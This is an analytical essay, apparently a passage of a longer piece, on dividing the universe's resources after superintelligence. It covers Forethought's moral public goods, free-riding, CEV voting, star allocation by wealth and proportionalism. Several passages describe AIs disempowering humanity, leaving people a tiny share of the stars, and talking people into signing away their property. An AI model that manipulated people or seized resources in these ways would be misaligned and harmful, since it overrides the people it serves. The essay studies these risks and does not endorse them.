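| 2 | About one part in 90 million |

The shared aim does far better if only private spending has diminishing returns. With logarithmic private utility and constant returns to the shared aim, the AI gives each person 1/8,000 of a star and spends the rest on the shared aim. If the average star has half the mass of the Sun, each person still gets about 20 times the mass of the Earth.

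### Moral public goods

The research group Forethought, in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), studied aims of this kind. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. In Forethought's main example, ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each has the utility function

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

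Here x is what the person spends on basic needs, y is what they spend on things only they value, such as simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on a good they all value.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, spending for themselves | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
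| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When someone spends x dollars on basic needs, one more dollar is worth 1/(2√x). At $400 this falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar spent on private projects, so anyone acting alone spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on private projects. When people act together, everyone else matches each dollar that one person gives up. Together, these dollars are worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar spent on private projects. Each person therefore cuts their basic spending to $100, and their utility rises from 260 to 505.

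An AI that adds up everyone's utilities with equal weights would choose the third row and spend 99% of the money on the shared good. An AI that serves one owner, as in the first row, would spend nothing on it, even though it would also be a single decision-maker.

Forethought concludes that people should distribute power widely, since more people means more support for shared aims, but should keep governments that can tax everyone to pay for them. It also suggests that which aims people share may matter more than how much they care about them. The conclusion is weaker for other utility functions. With logarithmic utility, for example, people spend the same fraction of their resources on shared goods however cheap those goods become. This is why the shared aim got only a millionth of the resources at an η of 1, and more supporters wouldn't have raised that.

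Forethought argues that very rich people would soon satisfy any wants that have a limit, so they would spend most of their money on wants that have none. That is plausible for anyone who has such wants, but it is a guess about how people would spend more wealth than anyone has yet had.

### The free-rider problem

Each person would most like to keep their own money while everyone else pays for the shared good. Forethought initially hoped that superintelligent AI would solve this by making contracts cheap and reliable, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid.

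One option is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or misjudged person can stop the deal. If only 90% have to sign, people may hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a dollar for themselves, and each signer pays $1 if at least 900 sign. Success is worth $9 to each person. If everyone signs with the same probability, chosen so that nobody would gain by changing it, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

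The odds can be much worse in a large population. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001% of private spending, success would bring each person $900 of benefit for $1, but Forethought's equation gives it a chance of only about 0.1%. (Forethought states 0.001%, apparently by writing a fraction as a percentage.)

People who can rewrite their own values could also avoid contributing by making themselves stop caring about the shared good before the negotiations, so that nobody would offer them a contract. The organiser could promise to include everyone who had ever cared about it, but then the organiser and the potential contributors would be racing to commit first.

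This trick gains a person nothing under a summed objective. If one of the eight billion people in the first example stopped caring about the shared aim, the aim's weight would fall from 8,000 to 7,999.999999. The AI would still spend everything on the aim, and that person would get no private resources. They could still gain by exaggerating how much they wanted private resources, if the AI's scale allowed it.

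The drawback is that the AI doesn't need anyone's consent. If 80 million of the eight billion cared only about their private projects, the shared aim would still have a weight of 7,920, and those people would get nothing they valued. Under a voluntary contract, they could have refused and kept their equal shares. Forethought raises a similar objection to taxation, which makes people pay for goods they don't care about.

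### Why cooperators need the same weights

People may be able to cooperate without a contract if they think alike. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who can't communicate each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each player does better by taking the $5, whatever the others do, but they get $38 each if everyone gives and only $5 each if everyone takes. Oesterheld argues that players who reason in the same way should give, because each player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

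Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that it probably contains many agents who think like us but whom we can never contact. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering is left, while an art lover elsewhere lives among plenty of both art and suffering. Each could do more for the other's aim than for their own. He argues that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give everyone the same gain from cooperating. They should even help agents who can't help them in return, since they may depend on help from agents they can't repay. This protects weak parties better than ordinary bargaining does.

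Treutlein shows why the weights have to match. Suppose agents in two places care about both Ann's aims and Ben's but weigh them differently. The first agent could produce one more unit of utility for Ben by giving up one unit of Ann's. The second could produce three more units for Ann by giving up one of Ben's. If both make these changes, Ben loses nothing and Ann gains two units. Such improvements remain possible until both agents trade off Ann's utility against Ben's at the same rate, as they do when they maximise the same weighted sum.

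The proof assumes that what happens in one place doesn't affect the value of what happens in another. This excludes, for example, people who care about average happiness across the universe. It also assumes that the possible trade-offs vary smoothly, since at a sharp corner slightly different weights can lead to the same choice. The theorem doesn't determine what the common weights should be.

A compromise may also be unstable, because some agents might do better by leaving to cooperate among themselves. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise exists if those who leave expect the worst reasonable response from the rest. If the rest would simply pursue their own aims, there may be no stable compromise, since cooperation between two agents can hurt a third.

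Bargaining rules also differ in how they count people who share an aim. In one of Treutlein's examples, two of three players have the same utility function, and cooperation creates a surplus. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives half the surplus to the pair's aim and half to the third player's, as if the pair were one person. Treutlein thinks this is wrong. The Nash rule would give the pair's aim two thirds, and maximizing the equally weighted sum of utilities would give it all of the surplus.

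All of this depends on how strongly the agents' decisions are linked. Forethought likes the approach because it removes the incentive to free-ride. Anyone who kept their money would have evidence that others like them were keeping theirs. But people who consider only the direct effects of their choices would still have no reason to contribute.

### What sharing an aim means for one person

Someone whose aim is popular may get far more than an equal share of resources could provide, even though their own support makes no difference to the result. In the first example, 7.999 billion of the eight billion supporters would have to lose interest before the AI changed its plan. An aim that only one person holds loses all its weight if that person changes their mind, but the AI will pursue it only if doing so takes almost nothing from anyone else.

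People sometimes do better by joining a smaller group. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values spending on their nation 100 times as much as spending on a good that everyone values. This person would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people, because 1 billion × 100 is more than 10 billion × 1. But suppose ten nations of about a billion people each felt this way, and each extra unit of spending was worth as much as the last. An AI maximising the sum of everyone's values would then give everything to the largest nation, even if it was only slightly larger than the others. The other nine would get nothing, when either an equal division or spending on the universal good would have been better for them.

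People can also share a wish for something harmful or worthless. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves, which it considers worthless rather than harmful. Adding up people's shared wishes would give these more weight, just as it would a faint wish for happy civilisations. Forethought doesn't expect such wishes to outweigh the benefits of cooperation, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

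### Agreement and lone wishes under CEV

In coherent extrapolated volition, a wish's influence depends partly on how many people share it and how strongly they feel about it. In the 2004 version, Yudkowsky also gave a wish less influence if it was hard to predict or contradicted itself, or if the person who has it today would struggle to understand the wiser version of it.

The 2004 rules also make it easier to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. A weighted sum treats the two alike, since a gain of 1 always offsets a loss of 1. A faint wish shared by eight billion people might therefore achieve less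 under CEV than under a weighted sum, because CEV needs more agreement to steer towards one particular future. Before finishing the paper, though, Yudkowsky decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's starting procedure, because a duty to compromise could make the procedure too hard to improve.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) isn't meant to fulfil every wish that only one person has. Yudkowsky's rule of leaving disagreements alone protects someone who can satisfy such a wish without help, but doesn't help someone who needs the AI's resources to satisfy it.

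A reader asked what would happen if one rare person had a better vision of the future. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can judge what is better only by working out what people would want if they were wiser. The vision would count if others would come to share it, so someone alone today could have billions of supporters after extrapolation. He expected agreement to grow as people corrected factual mistakes and outgrew impulses they disliked in themselves. He added that the wishes of people who hate each other tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

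A minority can sometimes block a plan. In his later account, Yudkowsky argued that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to stop it, because few others would gain much from it. A weighted sum can give the same result. With equal weights, if 5% of people would each lose one unit of utility, they can block a plan unless the other 95% would gain more than about 0.053 units each.

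This doesn't protect a minority from a majority that cares enough. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of people might vote to exclude the other 20% from the process, or to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the planned outcome, with the power only to stop it. He later proposed a yes-or-no vote based on the extrapolated wishes of those who had contributed to the project. If they rejected the outcome, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore others if they had the power. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down.

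In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares about an issue usually won't risk a civil war over it. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49% of a population without sacrifice or risk. An AI that guarantees victory to the majority removes this protection. One remedy is to make victory uncertain, so that people's representatives have a reason to negotiate.

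But a minority can have too much power in such negotiations. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg that the negotiations shouldn't start from a lottery for dictator. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. Each ordinary person's expected utility from the lottery is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so ordinary people would rather give that 1% every resource in the universe than face the lottery.

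The count also depends on whom the AI includes. Yudkowsky chose all living humans because the boundary was simple enough for people to agree on. A reader doubted that this choice was obvious, since others could argue for including all creatures or everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their present influence. The reader also pointed out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project would need.

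### Whether shared values would stay shared

People who seem to want the same thing might disagree once an AI pursued it to the limit. A common argument about AI is that two goals can lead to the same actions in familiar situations but very different ones when a powerful AI searches through every possible future. The best future by one goal might then be almost worthless by the other. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks why this should apply to the goals of AIs but not to the differences between people.

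Classical utilitarians, for example, want to maximise happiness, but they might split into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness, each seeing little value in a universe full of another group's version. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree with classical utilitarians on many everyday questions but might prefer an empty universe. Carlsmith also has friends who would accept repeating the best experience for ever, or living in a perfect simulation, but Yudkowsky has given both as examples of futures that would lose nearly everything of value.

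One reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* relies on a weaker assumption, that people might partly agree and settle their remaining disagreements by trading.

How much a split matters depends on how much people value each other's versions. Suppose the eight billion supporters of the shared aim divide into equal groups, each with its own version. If each group sees no value in the others' versions, splitting into 1,000 groups reduces the weight of each version from 8,000 to 8, and with more than 8,000 groups, private spending outweighs any version. But if everyone values the other versions at 1% of their own, each version keeps a weight of at least 80 however many groups there are. People's values don't have to match exactly, then, but the AI would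 still have to choose whose version to pursue, and everyone else would get only 1% of what they could have had.

Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better universe than an AI that only wanted paperclips. He suggests that much of the danger comes from giving anyone total power to pursue their goals, and that people live together now partly because they limit each other's power. But having several powerful agents isn't enough, because someone with enough power has to care about good outcomes.

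A reader objected that the worry seems to imply that ordinary population growth is bad for us, since it adds people whose values differ from ours. The reader doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion, even with ten times the relative power. This is a good reply where people create wealth and trade with each other, but it is weaker for a fixed number of stars, because ten times as many people with unrelated wishes would cut an equal share to a tenth. But if the newcomers shared even a faint common aim with everyone else, they would also give that aim ten times the weight in the AI's objective.

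## Judging whether a tiny share of a vast total is enough

A tenth of an equal share would still be billions of stars. Since 2025, people have argued about whether anyone should be content with that much, mostly in debates about property.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that even if a few AI shareholders owned everything, his well-off readers would at worst each get a terraformed moon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and the moons would come from his galaxies. A moon the size of ours has about 4 × 10⁻²⁹ of the mass of the reachable stars.

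Alexander put the argument more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are today if charity and government redistributed 1% of all wealth, or 0.0001% if the economy grew a millionfold. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He accepted that people who lose their jobs early might have a very bad time before the growth arrives. Apart from that risk, he thought that turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one before the singularity would bring little except pride.

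### The stars divided by present wealth

*If the stars were given out today* calculates how many stars each person would get if they were divided in proportion to wealth. With $450 trillion of wealth in the world and 2 × 10²¹ stars, a person would get 4.4 million stars for each dollar they own. If people settled only the Milky Way, they would get one star for every $4,500.

| Net worth | Part of the population | Stars each, reachable universe | Stars each, Milky Way only |
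|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6.0 × 10¹¹ | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 7.9 × 10¹² | 400 |

People in the poorest group would average about an eightieth of an equal share, which is still 3% of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. The 26 people with more than $50 billion would average about five million such galaxies each. These are only averages, and people who own nothing would get no stars. The abundance also depends on reaching other galaxies. If there were only the Milky Way to divide, about six of the poorest people would have to share each star.

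### The case that a sliver is a permanent loss

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) considers AIs that care just enough about humanity to keep it going on a tiny part of the universe. Nesov expected life there to be as good as the available matter allowed, because a superintelligence could fix almost any other limitation with very few resources. It wouldn't provide more matter, since the AIs want that for themselves.

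Nesov described two ways the shortage would hurt. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so nobody in humanity's part could ever grow to match the strongest AIs. Long after the stars have burned out, a civilisation with fewer resources will also have to shrink or stop sooner. Someone else could describe the same future as one where humanity survives and does well, so people can easily disagree about the description while expecting the same events.

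If a little energy satisfies an AI's concern for people, as in the earlier threshold calculation, the AI gives them a tiny share across a huge range of weights on that concern. One commenter thought this future was fragile, because AIs that cared slightly less would let people die out and AIs that cared slightly more would share power. That would be true of an AI whose goals were all linear in resources.

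A forum critic of AI 2040 made a similar case about inequality between people. In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to space and may sell them, so those who are rich when superintelligence arrives can buy other people's galaxies. The critic argued that 1,000 galaxies hold about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one, and that energy can be used to extend life, so someone with one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as someone with 1,000.

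By a rough calculation, if someone could store the hydrogen in a star of half the Sun's mass and fuse it without waste, it would supply the 100 watts one person uses for about 10³⁵ years. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. The owner of a whole galaxy would run short of energy only after living far longer than 10³⁵ years, or after becoming something that needs far more than 100 watts. So the critic's complaint is strong only if a person's billionth period of ten billion years is worth about as much as the first, or if people want to grow without limit.

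### Two people with the same share

Suppose two people each control a trillionth of the 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is two billion stars. Clara wants a long, comfortable life, and a trillion years would satisfy her. The fuel for that would weigh about 7,000 tonnes, roughly as much as the Eiffel Tower. A moon would provide plenty of material for her home and spare parts, so she would gain nothing from doubling her share.

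David wants as many flourishing lives as possible. His two billion stars could support about 3 × 10⁴² century-long lives at 100 watts each. That is far more people than have ever lived, but only a trillionth of the number he would create with all the stars. Doubling his share would double the number of lives. He has done well compared with having nothing, but almost none of what he wanted may ever exist.

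David may also get nearly everything he wants, because his satisfaction doesn't depend on who does the work. If the other owners use their stars as he would, he gets what he wants without owning anything. Suppose they produce 1% as many flourishing lives per star as he would. His own share adds almost nothing to the total. Persuading the others to raise that figure from 1% to 1.0000001% would add about 1,000 times as many flourishing lives as doubling his holding.

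Alexander gave his readers similar advice. He compared St Veronica, whom people remember for handing Jesus a cloth, with someone who spends the years before superintelligence trying to get a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a related conclusion more formally. It argues that events other than extinction can have effects on astronomical timescales, so people who care equally about all periods should try to improve the values, institutions and distributions of power that this century might lock in.

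Clara and David would also disagree about when to build superintelligence. Nesov suggested that humanity might get far more of the universe by waiting perhaps 1,000 years than by accepting a tiny share within ten. By Ord's estimate, waiting that long would put only about one in five million galaxies out of reach. If David thought the AIs would do nothing he valued with their share, he should prefer waiting even if it had only a one-in-a-million chance of getting humanity the whole universe. Clara would probably die during the wait, so she would prefer to build it sooner.

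Nesov thought that people who gave Clara's reason for hurrying should be more interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can restore them. A commenter answered that a restored person might only be a copy, and that a long civil crisis could interrupt the freezing. Clara can reasonably want to go on living without believing that cryonics would let her.

### When rank matters

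Neither Clara nor David cares how much their neighbours own, but many people do. If Clara's satisfaction depended on her wealth relative to the average, multiplying everyone's wealth by a million would not make her any more satisfied. In the table, the richest group has about 2,500 times as many stars per person as the poorest, whether they divide the reachable universe or only the Milky Way.

Alexander conceded that it might bother people if a neighbour permanently had a bigger moon. He answered that wealth is only one kind of status, and that Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton have different kinds from Jeff Bezos. This would help people who can choose what they compete at, but not someone who wants to be first among everyone alive, because only one person can be first no matter how much growth there is.

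Relative wealth can matter even to people who don't care about rank. One of the AI 2040 critic's readers argued that property is power, and that beyond a certain point the rich use what they have to take more from the poor, often legally. The argument that Clara needs only a moon to be fine in absolute terms therefore works only if something stops people with millions of galaxies from taking her moon.

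### Keeping hold of a galaxy

If Clara had a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing everything she owned, she would keep her property for a million years on average, whether it was a moon or 1,000 galaxies. Someone who wants a long life therefore soon gains more from lowering that risk than from owning more.

Several critics doubt that today's property rights would secure people even a tiny share. One pointed out that these rights are entries in government databases, which work because somebody enforces them. The Aztecs owned their gold, and the Spanish took it anyway. Even an AI that formally respected contracts could talk people into signing their property away, and several AIs that respected each other's property would not need to respect humans' property too. An AI that cared about humanity would also have no obvious reason to preserve the fortunes people happened to have when it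 arrived.

Alexander replied that nobody gets anything if the AIs are misaligned. But if companies manage to make AIs follow written rules, he said, those rules will probably require them to obey the law, and money might survive because nobody has time to replace it. This is a reasonable defence of property as one possible outcome, but it makes getting the moon depend on solving alignment in a particular way. Alexander had earlier discussed other possibilities in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, including governments requiring AIs to obey them rather than the companies that built them.

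Legal ownership could also survive but become worthless. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares today's investors to landowners before the industrial revolution. The landowners kept their land, but factories earned much higher returns, and industrialists who started with far less overtook them. The forum post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* lists three things that have let ordinary people profit from shares: prices tend to rise, investors can get enough information to choose well, and a stake is easy to defend. Any of these could fail when AIs make most decisions.

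Slow dilution would do less harm than confiscation. If someone's holdings grew one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's, their share would shrink to about 1/23,000 of its original size over 1,000 years. If they started with an equal share of the stars, they would still have about ten million stars. Clara wouldn't notice the loss, but David would have lost nearly everything he cared about.

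Distance also makes trades harder to enforce once people have settled other galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a trade in which Earl runs hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, on Andy's behalf. Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he learns that Andy has cheated, and the news may take even longer to reach Andy's other partners. The remedy in the title is to put a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves to settle space.

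AI 2040 assumes much more security than we have now, so Clara would have little to worry about in that world. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that fully aligned AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons in the scenario, so nobody can use them to seize power. Everyone also receives a yearly dividend, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices.

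The forum critic accepted those assumptions and still objected to letting people sell their claims to space. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who ended up controlling the economy. The critic suggested banning the sale of space resources, as many countries ban the sale of organs. A ban would protect people from bad deals, but it would also stop Clara from giving David the two billion stars she doesn't need.

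Another suggestion was to allocate only the first 1,000 light-years now and settle the rest later, one shell of space at a time. That would leave almost all stars unallocated, since only about ten million lie within 1,000 light-years of Earth, or one for every 800 people. A reader worried that people would win the later rounds by copying themselves. The critic proposed counting all of a person's copies as one claimant, though that would require deciding when a copy has changed enough to become someone else.

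The critic also thought that calling permanent inequality tolerable would make it more likely, and would encourage people to grab what they could before superintelligence arrived. The AI Futures Project describes AI 2040 as a recommendation, so this is a fair complaint about its choice of ending. But the inequality may not last, even without new rules. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Inequality &lt;&gt; Democracy &lt;&gt; ASI* that voters tolerate inequality because they believe it brings growth, and that they will vote against it once AIs do all the work and allocate all the capital, though this assumes voters will still have the power to decide.

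### Keeping things in proportion

So far, the vastness of the total has made a small share look better, but it can also make the share feel pointless. Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, describe someone who donates $100 and saves Joanna from starving, then learns that millions of others are starving too. Saving her now seems to matter less, which they call the drop-in-the-ocean intuition. Several philosophers have dismissed this intuition because Joanna gains just as much however many others are starving.

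Lovett and Riedener defend a version of it called Proportionalism. They define a thing's importance as the most that anyone may fittingly care about it. They also use "normative mass" for how much it contains of whatever matters in itself, such as joy and suffering. The view is that

importance of f = normative mass of f / normative mass of the universe.

Lovett and Riedener start from the idea that we should care about things in proportion to their normative mass. But people can care only so much in total. If you give one thing more than its share of that total, you won't have enough left to care about everything else in proportion. They think you shouldn't do this, because it makes it impossible to have fitting attitudes overall.

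This doesn't excuse self-indulgence. Suppose saving Joanna has a normative mass of 100 and priority boarding on a flight has a normative mass of 1. If the universe's total normative mass rises from a million to a billion, the importance of each falls to a thousandth of what it was, but saving Joanna is still 100 times as important as priority boarding. Likewise, learning that there are 20 billion galaxies gives nobody a reason to prefer a bigger moon to helping other people.

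One odd result of the view is that a headache in a universe where nothing else matters would be more important than a murder in ours. Lovett and Riedener accept this, because the headache would be all that matters there. It is easier to accept if importance is only about how much to care, and they don't claim that the headache is worse than the murder.

Proportionalism also seems to leave people almost no room to care about their own lives. One of Lovett and Riedener's answers is to treat personal matters separately. Someone whose personal affairs make up a quarter of the universe's normative mass might then devote up to half their emotional life to them. If those affairs made up an eighth, the limit would fall to a quarter. Clara could then care a good deal about her moon, though less as the universe filled with other things that matter.

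### From doing good to having influence

The drop-in-the-ocean intuition applies only partly to influence. Joanna's meal stays the same size when more people are hungry, but what someone gets from an AI can change with the size of the total. With equal weights and shares, doubling the stars doubles what each person gets and leaves their fraction unchanged, while doubling the population halves both. The case resembles Joanna's only if the stars and the population both double, because each person then gets as much as before from a total twice as large. Someone who then feels that their influence has become pointless has lost nothing that Clara would want, and David may have gained if the newcomers share his aims.

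A small fraction of the stars could also hold a large fraction of what matters. If an AI turned the rest of the universe into paperclips, a moon full of happy people might hold nearly all the joy in the universe. By Proportionalism the moon would be enormously important, unless the size of the universe also counts, which Lovett and Riedener think it may. But the people on it would be no better off than if the rest of the universe were flourishing, and David would think the paperclip universe far worse. So we can't judge whether a share is enough by how important it is in this sense.

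People also easily choose the wrong total. Lovett and Riedener cite an experiment in which almost half the subjects preferred a programme that saved 225 of 230 people at risk to one that saved 230 of 920. Under proportionalism, that choice is wrong because lives saved should be compared with the whole world, and 230 lives are a larger share of it than 225. David would make the same mistake if he preferred owning 90% of one galaxy to owning 1% of 1,000 equally useful galaxies, which amounts to ten galaxies.

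The right choice is less clear when we don't know how much else the universe contains. In Lovett and Riedener's example, the universe's total value is equally likely to be 4 or 40. A new technology would add 1 in the first case and subtract 2 in the second. Its expected value is −0.5, so on the usual view nobody should develop it. But the average proportional change is half of 1/4 minus half of 2/40, or +0.1, which favours developing it. They leave open which rule is right. Averaging proportions would stop the possibility of an enormous universe from dominating every decision, as the square-root view dominated Dai's choice between projects. But following that rule would sometimes mean doing things we expect to make the world worse.

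Some reasons may not weaken as the universe fills up. Lovett and Riedener suggest that the reason not to punch someone doesn't depend on how much joy there is around Alpha Centauri. If rights work like this, then as more happens elsewhere, they become stronger relative to reasons based on total good. Taking Clara's moon would then wrong her just as much in a universe of 20 billion settled galaxies as in one with nobody else for light-years around.
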